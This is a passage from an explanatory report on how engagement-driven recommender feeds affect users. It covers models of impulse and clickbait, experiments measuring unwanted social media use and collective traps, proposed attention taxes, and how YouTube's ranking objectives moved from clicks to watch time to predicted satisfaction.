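Here *s* is the time since that session, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that impulse and lasting value directly trigger, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. In most of the simulations *b*₁ was 4 and *b*₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the effect of impulse had fallen to 2% of its starting strength and the effect of lasting value to 37%.

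Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both effects if they fade at different speeds. When the researchers made the speeds equal in a simulation, their estimates of what the user valued became very inaccurate. A habit that brings someone back for months would therefore look like lasting value, and the researchers say they do not model long-term addiction. They also assume that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which is not true of real recommenders because they learn from each visit.

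The researchers tested the method only on simulated data generated from the same model. It recovered the user's preferences well, but one of the tests used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. They suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if those users value the same things.

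More recent work uses real data but doesn't test the central assumption. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people on one platform came back sooner after longer sessions. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after those under five minutes. This was not an experiment, and keen users may simply have longer sessions and visit more often. Impulse could also explain a return within hours. More usefully, the study found that heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of who would keep coming back, while saving items was one of the better signs.

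The experiment by Zou and colleagues described earlier offers some support for using return visits, since next-day returns rose when the recommender stopped treating bored viewing as interest. Paying for a service is probably more deliberate than returning to it. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) finds that engagement and commitment diverge for polarising news, and warns that editors who pursue clicks and sharing may lose subscribers. Neither result shows that people who return or pay are glad they spent the time.

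### Creators who compete on clickbait

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the available content as fixed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, instead ask what creators will make if a platform ranks by engagement. In their model, each creator chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put into an item. Both raise engagement, but clickbait takes less effort. Users like quality, dislike clickbait, and refuse any item that would leave them worse off than their outside option. The platform shows each user the most engaging item they would accept, and creators gain only if the platform shows their work.

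In a simple version:

engagement = quality + clickbait

user's utility = baseline + quality − clickbait/tolerance

Suppose adding clickbait takes no effort and the baseline and the tolerance are both 1. If the platform chooses items at random, creators gain nothing from extra effort, so they all post plain items and the user gets a utility of 1. If it ranks by engagement, a plain item loses to one with clickbait. A creator who adds 0.5 of quality can add 1.5 of clickbait before the user refuses the item, which leaves the user with 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Every creator adds as much clickbait as the user will accept, so the user is worse off than with random recommendations, even though the items are higher in quality.

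Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random choice whenever users all have the same tolerance and the baseline is above zero. If the baseline is zero or lower, users get nothing under either system. When users differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them, and the researchers construct examples of both cases.

The comparison makes random choice look better than it is, because in the model a plain item is worth the same to everyone with the same tolerance. A real random feed would show people sports they don't follow and videos in languages they don't speak. The theorem is better read as showing that a ranking rule can cancel all the benefit of better content by rewarding creators for adding things that users dislike.

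The model also implies that attempts to suppress clickbait can lower the average quality of what users see. When the tricks take more effort but are still worthwhile, creators spend more of their effort on them. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

The researchers tested one prediction on real data, that clickbait and quality are positively correlated. They expected this because an item with more clickbait needs more quality to keep users from refusing it. They used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users, treating an angry tone as a sign of clickbait and the number of likes as a sign of quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is weak support. Likes are a form of engagement, so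 the result may only mean that angry tweets get more likes. The data do not test the claim about random recommendations.

### Do earlier videos affect later ones?

In the two-selves model, each item is as likely to hook the user as the one before. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, analysed two sets of real viewing records, one of which covers about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers. They found instead that earlier viewing in a session at first strengthened a user's response to a video, which they measured by combining the predicted chance of a click with the share of the video watched. The effect lasted an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, after which people seemed to tire.

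Xu and colleagues call this pattern addiction, a strong term for something that peaks within seven minutes. They also treat clicks and watching as a measure of utility, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues reject. Still, the finding suggests that *p* changes during a session. If so, the exact formulas would no longer hold, but the user would still lose *W* on every unwanted item.

Kleinberg and colleagues also modelled sessions in which items become steadily less valuable, and users behaved much the same. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes that extended use reduces a person's interest, which gives a company that cares about long-term engagement its own reason to suggest a break.

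### Users who misjudge themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self can't control every lapse but correctly predicts how much harm the lapses will do. Users need to know only how much good a visit usually does them, not the values of *p* and *q*.

The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose *p* is really 0.95 but the user believes it is 0.8. The user opens the app expecting a utility of 6, but the average session lasts 29 items, 19 of them unwanted, and yields a utility of −9. Someone who never corrects the mistake will keep coming back at a loss, so the company won't see a sudden departure that would reveal the problem. Experiments can measure how well people predict their own use.

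*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to let users train the algorithm by refusing tempting items. If a tempting video holds someone for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for ten, an algorithm that maximises minutes will switch to the rewarding kind only if the user turns down the tempting kind more than half the time. Users who refuse give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, which is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Those who don't will keep getting the tempting kind.

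Shirali proves that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce the foresight users need. The same reasoning applies to a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming whatever they say. These mathematical results assume idealised users and an algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves.

### Which self should count?

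Kleinberg and colleagues define utility by the reflective self's preferences, which they explicitly treat as the person's actual ones. Whatever the impulsive self enjoys after the first phase therefore adds nothing to utility.

That choice affects the size of the loss. At *p* = 10/11, the user loses 10 from the ten unwanted items if they give no real pleasure, 5 if each gives 0.5, and nothing if the pleasure is worth as much as the alternative, though the user has still stayed longer than planned. The reflective self may also be repeating other people's opinions, as some of the guilty scrollers whom Schoetensack and colleagues interviewed seemed to do.

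Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, score each item for "enrichment", meaning whatever the user genuinely wants to get from it, and for temptation, without naming a true self. They also let the value of what the user would otherwise be doing vary from moment to moment, whereas the original model fixes it at *W*. For example, someone who would otherwise be gambling may benefit from a tempting science video, while a student with an exam tomorrow may be best served by a dull recommendation or none.

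Worthy recommendations can also fail because nobody watches them. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

Anwar and colleagues used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, to test a recommender built on these ideas. It gave users more enrichment than systems based on ratings or clicks alone. But the test was partial. The ratings don't record which films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices, and they assumed that temptation never affects a rating.

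The case for siding with the reflective self is strongest when people give something up to act on its wishes. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many users choose to add break reminders to their feeds. If that number rises as a company optimises for engagement, users are trying to get some of their time back.

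## Experiments that measure unwanted social media use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, gave American adults a tool for limiting their own phone use and tracked how they used it for about three months in 2020. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time participants spent on six kinds of app, or 48 minutes a day. About half of that estimate comes from observed behaviour, and the rest from a model of how habits form.

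### The experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants were aged 18 to 64, used an Android phone, and installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which logged what was on the screen every five seconds. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the average participant used their phone for 333 minutes a day, including 153 minutes on these apps. The researchers count all of this time as social media use, although people also use browsers to shop and work.

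The analysis covers the 1,933 people who completed the study, out of about 2,000 who took part. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus for using the six apps less. For three weeks, they earned $2.50 for each hour they cut, up to $150 in total. The researchers told them about the bonus three weeks before it began, to see whether they would prepare for it.

A separate random draw let 60% of participants set daily time limits on their apps, with no reward for doing so. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Some people could reopen it at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend the limit at all.

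### What the bonus showed about habit

While the bonus was running, the people who had it used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a 39% cut. Evidently, they would rather have $2.50 an hour and do something else than spend that time scrolling.

In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less. They no longer had a financial reason to hold back, so the researchers conclude that using the apps less had weakened the desire to use them. Economists call this habit formation. Participants may also have lost touch with people online or found other things to do. A habit is not harmful in itself, since daily piano practice also becomes easier to keep up.

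Participants knew that their use was habit-forming. They predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, which was almost exactly right, and that some of the effect would last. The researchers calculate that someone acting on this knowledge would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants actually cut it by two minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. People seem to understand that using the apps now will lead them to use the apps more later, but to ignore this when deciding how much to use them.

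### What the limits showed about self-control

A person with no self-control problem has little reason to limit tomorrow's app use, because they can just stop tomorrow, and the limit would be a nuisance if their plans changed. So people who choose a limit and keep it probably expect to use the app more than they now think they should.

At some point in the study, 89% of participants with the tool set a limit low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. It would have fallen further if they had extended their limits less often.

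Participants would also give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. About 58% would forgo at least some money, and 20% would forgo more than $10. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, which costs nothing to give. The researchers carried out the choices of only about one in 500 participants, but nobody knew in advance whose would count.

Participants also predicted their own use fairly well. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated it by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent average. The average participant is therefore closer to the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who foresees most lapses than to one who keeps returning without noticing that it leaves them worse off. The reminders, which people don't usually get, may have made these predictions more accurate.

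The limits freed 22 minutes a day, but participants spent about 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps and, by their own estimate, about four more on the same services on other devices. That left roughly six minutes for everything else. This doesn't mean that the limits failed, since participants could have limited the other apps too and mostly chose not to.

### From 24 minutes to 48

The figure of 48 minutes comes from putting the two treatments together in a model. The calculation has three steps.

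First, the bonus shows how strongly use responds to price. Paying $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so paying about $2.68 would cut it by an hour.

Next, the researchers assume that the limits removed temptation entirely. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Temptation therefore has the same effect as a subsidy of

2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 for each hour of use

Finally, the model adds habit. According to the estimates, an extra minute a day in one three-week period directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and ever smaller amounts later, for a total of about 0.49. A person who always overuses the apps is also carrying the habit from earlier overuse, which itself adds to the habit. The long-run effect is

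24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the 153 minutes that participants averaged at the start.

The habit step is the weakest. The effect of the limits shrank over the 12 weeks, to 19 minutes a day in the final week, but if the step is right, it should have grown as old habits faded. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The experiment supports a reduction of about 22 minutes a day much more firmly than a reduction of 48 minutes.

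The assumption about temptation probably makes the estimate too low, because people who extend their own limits are still giving in. When the researchers estimated temptation in other ways, such as from how much participants valued the bonus, they got figures of about $1 to $3 an hour.

### Large differences between people, small changes in mood

The average of 48 minutes describes few individuals well. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), an update of the work, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Many people therefore spend little unwanted time on the apps, and a minority accounts for a large share of the total.

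Cutting down had only a small effect on how people felt. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Most of the improvement was in concentration, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had no statistically clear effect on the index.

Studies that pay people to deactivate their accounts have produced similar results. Allcott and colleagues report in the update that four weeks off Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 study, and that an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 in a 2025 study.

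A sceptic could reasonably ask why people who recovered so much wasted time are not much happier. One possible reason is that these experiments lasted only weeks. Another is that people spent most of the recovered time on ordinary activities that were only slightly better than scrolling, which is consistent with the money estimates.

### What an excess hour costs

Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. In the 2026 update, they scale this to a full year and 254 million American social media users, which gives a loss of about $20.3 billion.

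The loss per person is small because an excess hour still has some value. Someone without temptation would stop when another minute on the app was worth as much as the best alternative. The first minute past that point is worth only slightly less than the alternative. By the last minute, the app is worth $1.09 an hour less. If its value falls in a straight line, the average loss is half that, or about 54 cents an hour. Over 24.3 excess minutes a day, this comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 in three weeks.

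Dividing the $4.62 by the full 48 minutes a day gives an even lower figure, about 28 cents per excess hour. But the $4.62 loss was calculated on 24 minutes, and the 48 minutes also include the effect of habit. Applying the rate of 54 cents per hour to all 48 minutes is more consistent and doubles the national total. The researchers don't do this, because the experiment can't show whether a long habit of using social media is itself good or bad for people.

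Valuing the hours at a wage gives far larger totals. The table applies three prices to the 254 million users. The second row uses the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the third uses an illustrative wage of $20.

| Loss per excess hour | Total at 24.3 minutes a day | Total at 48 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 54 cents | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $7.25 | $270 billion | $540 billion |
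| $20 | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The price put on an hour of time therefore matters much more than the dispute over habit. A wage is the right price only for someone who would otherwise have been earning it, would not have minded the work, and got nothing from the app. Participants' choices don't support a figure that high. At $20 an hour, a limit that saved them 24.3 minutes a day would have been worth about $170 over three weeks, but they gave up an average of $4.20 to have it.

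The $4.20 figure probably understates the value of the time saved. The researchers offered no more than $20 for giving up the tool, and participants who lost it could still have used the free limits built into their phones. But only a very large correction would raise the figure to $170.

The loss is also small compared with what people seem to gain. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single social media platform generates between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, in the United States. The estimates of loss and surplus can both be right, because the unwanted hours are the least valuable ones and the wanted hours may be worth a lot.

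### Volunteers in the spring of 2020

These totals extrapolate from 1,933 volunteers to most of the country. The advertisements reached about 3.3 million people, and some 26,000 clicked. Participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall. When the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for such differences, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. Reweighting cannot correct for whatever makes a person willing to let an app record their phone use for months. The researchers also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone time, some of whom presumably had self-control problems.

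The experiment began in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. It is less clear that the pandemic made them worse at stopping. They gave broadly similar answers about their phone use in 2019 and in 2020, though they were recalling 2019. The effect of the limits also stayed fairly steady as the pandemic changed.

A bigger problem is that the estimates rely on behaviour from 2020. Facebook was the app that participants most wanted to use less, and TikTok was not among the six apps. Allcott and colleagues note that short video has grown dramatically since then and may be one of the most engaging features of social media. This could mean more unwanted time, more enjoyment, or both. The 2026 figure of $20.3 billion updates the number of users but not the data on their behaviour.

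The researchers also asked participants in surveys how much they would ideally use each app, then encouraged them to set limits to match. Fewer would probably have set limits without this help, since only 5% of those who completed the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many people want to cut down than of how many would do so if a company added a setting to a menu.

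The limits participants set still had an effect six weeks after the last survey. Some participants may have set them to please the researchers, but if that were the main reason, most would probably have dropped them once the surveys ended. Participants who set tighter limits also tended to report more addiction symptoms. A smaller, earlier experiment by the economist Hoong, which Allcott and colleagues cite as a forerunner, also found signs of substantial self-control problems.

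Even if all of these estimates are right, they would miss any people who use an app exactly as much as they plan to, but plan to use it only because everyone they know is there. The experiment could not detect this because it changed the behaviour of scattered individuals while their friends carried on as before.

### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

This is the situation that the crowd test describes, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, devised a way to measure it. In the summer of 2023 they asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, under three conditions:

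1. The student quits alone.
2. The student quits after the researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to quit for money.
3. All participating students at the university quit, including the student who is answering.

For the first two, students stated the payment they would need. For the third, they could either demand a payment or offer to give one up.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
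|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

People who wanted $55 to give up TikTok themselves would, on average, pay $24 to get rid of it for everybody. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, which can occur without any lapse of self-control.

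Ordinary estimates of consumer surplus miss the trap because they ask only about quitting alone. Suppose a campus without TikTok counts as zero. On the study's averages, a user on a campus with TikTok is at −$24. Since this user needs $55 to leave alone, being the only one without it must put them at −$79. The ordinary method compares −$24 with −$79 and reports a benefit of $55. The subtraction is correct, but the app has created most of the loss that it then saves the user from:

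benefit of staying = value of the app's existence − value of being left out

55 = −24 − (−79)

Studies usually set the harm of being left out at zero, so they count the $55 as the value of the app itself. The estimates of $50 billion to $300 billion per platform may be much too high to the extent that they also assume other people keep using the platform as before.

*Product market traps in social media*, a later brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), gives more evidence that being left out is what matters. Users who wished the platform did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, a reason given by 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Non-users disliked TikTok even more than users did, and 83% of non-users would pay to remove it from campus.

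The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of a collective break. Students valued keeping the apps even when everyone else would lose them too, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

### How real were the students' choices?

The amounts for quitting alone are fairly reliable, because the researchers used a lottery to select some students who would actually deactivate their accounts for money. The amounts for everyone quitting are less reliable. The researchers told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, but the recruiting company's panel included, on average, about 7% of the undergraduates at those universities. Students asked about Instagram estimated the chance of the mass deactivation happening at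 about 45%, which seems very optimistic.

In the study's trial registry entry, also titled *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn (2025) calls the designs "hypothetical-valuation" surveys. A student who doubts that a scheme will ever happen can offer $24 for it to express disapproval, without expecting to pay. But students who thought the scheme was more likely to happen gave the platforms an even lower value, so disbelief may have made the trap look smaller than it is.

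The sample is also selective. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey were willing to take part in a deactivation study. Those who declined presumably like the apps more. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part. The trap therefore looks less common than the main results suggest, but it still seems to affect many users.

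TikTok users' willingness to pay doesn't match their survey answers. Although 60% would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Perhaps many would enjoy a month off together without wanting to lose it for good. The case for a trap is also weaker for Instagram when measured in money, since most users would not pay to remove it and the average payment was only $6.

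Even a real mass deactivation might not return much time, because a campus that left TikTok might soon be in the same trap on Instagram. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with one person giving it up. It found that people valued other social apps substantially more when everyone left TikTok at once, presumably because their friends would be moving to those apps too.

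The answers also don't measure how many minutes the students waste. The study shows that many users would be glad if TikTok did not exist, but not how much of that is about time. They may object to all the time they spend on it, to the gossip, or to what it does to their friends.

### A tax on captured attention

If platforms take time that people would rather keep, a government could charge the platforms for it. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon propose a Pigouvian tax, which, like a carbon tax, makes a business pay for the harm it does to others. They regard attention as a common resource, like clean air, that platforms overuse because they pay nothing for the damage. The tax would reduce the profit from keeping people online, and the government could spend the revenue on education or mental health.

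In theory, the rate should equal the difference between what another unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform, at the level of use that is best for society. Nobody knows that figure, and Belgroun and colleagues admit that psychological harm is difficult to quantify and time is hard to price. A correct rate would also have to allow for benefits to others, such as better access to information.

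They therefore consider a simpler formula, which they take from Carnovale and Ramirez. The platform owes nothing for a user who stays below a daily threshold, and an increasing amount for each user who exceeds it:

tax = sum over all users of *f*(time − threshold), counting only users above the threshold

Carnovale and Ramirez tie *f* to the revenue from extra use instead of to the harm. The invented video app from earlier earns 15 cents an hour from advertising. If the threshold is one hour a day and the tax takes all the revenue above it, the company pays 30 cents in tax when a user watches for three hours, which is all it earned from the last two. The company then has no direct reason to keep anyone watching past the first hour. Belgroun and colleagues suggest a similar charge for notifications above a set number, since a company could otherwise respond by interrupting people more often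 for shorter visits.

This rate is easy to calculate, but it changes only the company's incentives. The app remains free to users and as tempting as before until the company redesigns it. *Digital Addiction* suggests a different rate, estimating that charging users $1.09 an hour would reduce the average participant's use to what they would choose in advance. If the company behind the invented app had to pay that charge instead, it would lose 94 cents on every hour of viewing and would have to close or start charging users. The bonus is the nearest thing to a test of such a charge, and it cut use sharply, though people may react differently to paying money than to earning it.

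No single hourly charge would suit everyone. At $1.09 an hour, people who hardly overuse the apps would pay for time they are happy with, while the charge would be too low for those who overuse them by more than 100 minutes a day. Charging only for use above a threshold would help only if the heavy users were also the dissatisfied ones, and someone who spends three hours a day talking to relatives abroad may regret none of it.

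The trap makes the effects of a tax even harder to calculate, because when some people leave a platform, those who remain have fewer friends to talk to there, while those who never joined feel less left out. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that a tax high enough to make every student in their sample quit would leave the students better off on average. They call such a shutdown unrealistic and probably undesirable, since many users benefit from the platform, but they expect that some smaller tax would also help. Their experiment compared a campus that has TikTok with one that doesn't, so it can't show what would happen if only a tenth of the users left. They also point out that a company might hide the tax from its users or compensate them for it.

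A Pigouvian tax may also be the wrong kind of tax here, because it is meant for harm to other people, and an hour lost to temptation is mainly the user's own loss. The case for one is stronger where a person's use puts pressure on friends to join, which is the harm that Bursztyn and colleagues measured.

Allcott and colleagues favour tools that users can adjust, because people differ so much. Among other measures, they suggest that governments could require apps to prompt people to set limits, or to come with a default limit that anyone can change or turn off. This would take a contented user a few seconds, but it would do little for people who don't think they have a problem. It is also unclear how hard a limit should be to extend, since people may abandon one that is too strict, and one that is too easy to extend won't restrain them. The researchers are now comparing the different waiting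 times from the 2020 experiment to see whether a delay of a few minutes is enough for the temptation to pass.

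## How YouTube, Facebook and X choose what their feeds maximise

Time limits and taxes leave the feed unchanged. A company could instead rank its feed by something other than how much people use it, and YouTube, Facebook and X have each announced that they were doing this. These announcements are much easier to find than details of what each company measures and what it does when the new measure conflicts with time spent.

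### From clicks to minutes on YouTube

Before 2012 YouTube designed its suggestions to produce views, and a click was enough to count as one. Cristos Goodrow, who helped to build the recommender, gave an example on YouTube's blog in 2021. A tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that promises them, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube then suggests a video of another fan doing the same. Each click counted as a view, so the metric could rise because people were failing to find what they wanted.

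On 15 March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, and it extended the change to search that October. Views immediately fell by 20%. According to Business Insider, Goodrow wavered between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and were watching for longer.

This was an improvement for the tennis fan, but besides sparing people misleading videos, YouTube also wanted them to spend more time on the site. In a post that August, it compared the 4 billion hours a month that people spent on YouTube with the several hours a day that households spent watching television, and concluded that "we've got a lot of growing to do". It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and noted that it also brought in more revenue.

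The post also warned creators that shortening their videos would not help them, because the system rewarded videos for contributing to "a longer viewing session on YouTube". So the company replaced an easily exploited measure with session length. Kleinberg and colleagues show that session length can't distinguish a better feed from one that is harder to leave.

### How the 2016 method predicts minutes

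Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* how YouTube built watch time into its ranking. One neural network picks candidate videos, and a second scores them using hundreds of facts about the video and the viewer, such as how many videos the viewer has watched from the same channel.

The second network learns from impressions, meaning occasions when YouTube showed someone a video they could click on. A standard method, logistic regression, would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The engineers changed the counting. An unclicked impression still counts once, but a clicked one counts in proportion to the time the person then spent watching. If YouTube shows *N* impressions, people click on *k* of them, and *T*₁ to *T*ₖ are the watch times, the network learns:

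odds = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ)/(*N* − *k*)

The average watch time per impression is the same sum divided by *N*. When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is almost equal to *N*, so the odds are almost equal to the expected watch time. They are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the share of impressions that people click on. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) puts *P* at about 1% for YouTube, so the odds there are about 1% too high.

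Suppose YouTube shows the bedroom commentary and the real highlights 1,000 times each:

| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Learned odds | True minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary with a misleading title | 30 | 1 | 30/970 = 0.031 | 0.030 |
| Match highlights | 10 | 6 | 60/990 = 0.061 | 0.060 |

A system that ranked by clicks would put the commentary first, while this one puts the highlights first by a wide margin.

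The shortcut fails if people watch a large share of the videos they are shown. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* describes a simulation in which half of the impressions led to viewing, and the method estimated an average watch time of 12.6 when the true average was 6.3. The method therefore doesn't suit a feed where every video plays automatically, unless engineers redefine a "click" as something rarer, such as an unusually long view.

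Covington and colleagues also gave every user the same number of training examples when they trained the first network, so that a small group of very active users would not dominate what it learned. But weighting by time does not measure how much a user valued each minute. The woman in the earlier example watched 20 minutes of the cooking videos she came for and 25 minutes of dull ones that started automatically, so the dull ones count for more.

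The engineers knew about the gap and wrote that "we rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction". They trained on viewing records instead of surveys or thumbs-up ratings because they had vastly more viewing records.

### Stars, predictions and the value of leaving

By 2021 Goodrow was telling readers that "not all watchtime is equal", and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube responded by asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Since few people respond, a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. Bergen and Shaw (2019) had already reported, in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, that the company was using a metric of that name while still deciding what quality meant.

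Engineers sometimes use "satisfaction" to describe viewers' behaviour rather than what viewers say. Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, summarises a Google paper of that year in which the satisfaction objectives include likes and dismissals, which are also behaviour. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video service that measures satisfaction as a weighted sum of play time, completed videos, likes, shares and comments. Its engineers set the weights by studying how each relates to the time people later spend in the app. A system like this could raise its satisfaction score without making viewers more satisfied.

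YouTube's more recent ranking function seems to be a more serious attempt. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos, and later on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Its main target is viewers' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time. It sorts videos by:

score = P(click)/(P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

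P(leave) is the probability that a viewer who reaches the video in the list will give up on the list. Lift is the future satisfaction expected if the viewer clicks, minus the future satisfaction expected if they leave. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 2% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 3. It scores 0.1/0.12 × 3 = 2.5. Another has a 20% chance of a click, a 20% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 4. It scores 0.2/0.4 × 4 = 2. The first video ranks higher, although the second would get more clicks and is worth more to those who click.

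The subtraction matters because people who leave one list often find something elsewhere on YouTube. When the engineers removed the subtraction in a test, satisfaction from the watch page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. Without the subtraction, viewing that would have happened anyway was counted as the page's contribution.

This comes close to the alternatives test, since it compares watching a video with not watching it. But the value of leaving includes only what the viewer will later get from YouTube, so if someone closes the app and sleeps well, the sleep isn't counted. The new system's gains were also modest. The first version raised the company's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a later improvement added another 0.66%.

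YouTube's latest public account of what its feed maximises is an interview it published in September 2026 with Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery. PPC Land reports that Beaupré described the objective as long-term user value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel they got value from the service. YouTube uses watch time, likes and surveys, and weights them differently depending on the person, device and moment. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," Beaupré said, giving the example of a viewer who waits for a payoff that never comes.

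A company employee conducted the interview, and no data accompanied it. Some of YouTube's other decisions seem to conflict with the stated aim. In December 2025 it gave creators a tool for testing titles that picks the winner by watch time per impression, the same quantity used in the 2016 method. In June 2026 it replaced the dislike button in Shorts with a heart, which removed one way for viewers to show that they had not enjoyed a video.

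### Regretted videos and buttons that barely work

To check what viewers think of YouTube's choices, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 37,380 volunteers to install an extension for reporting videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021).

Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem", partly because 71% of volunteers' reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended. That figure is weak evidence, because Mozilla also cites YouTube's statement that recommendations account for at least 70% of watch time. Recommended videos therefore drew about as many reports as their share of watch time would predict. Stronger evidence is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, though people may be more forgiving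 of videos they chose themselves.

htxt's *Mozilla’s crowdsourced report about YouTube raises concerns* (2021) quotes Mozilla's own warning that the volunteers "are a particular group of people". People who install a tool for reporting regrets probably have more of them, or at least feel more strongly about them.

The study also provides very little evidence about lost time. Someone who lost an evening to harmless cooking videos would have had no particular video to report. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, and its examples are mostly of misinformation, violence, hate speech and scams. Its research assistants judged that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended there.

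A second Mozilla study, *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether viewers can correct the feed themselves. Mozilla randomly assigned participants to six groups, and the extension added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube for five of them. In four groups, the button performed a different action for each group: sending YouTube a dislike, sending "not interested", sending "don't recommend channel", or removing the video from the participant's watch history. In the fifth, a placebo group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube still recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

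YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button reduced unwanted recommendations by 43%, and removing a video from the watch history reduced them by 29%, according to Deccan Herald. Disliking a video reduced them by only 12%, and clicking "Not interested" by 11%. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls had no effect.

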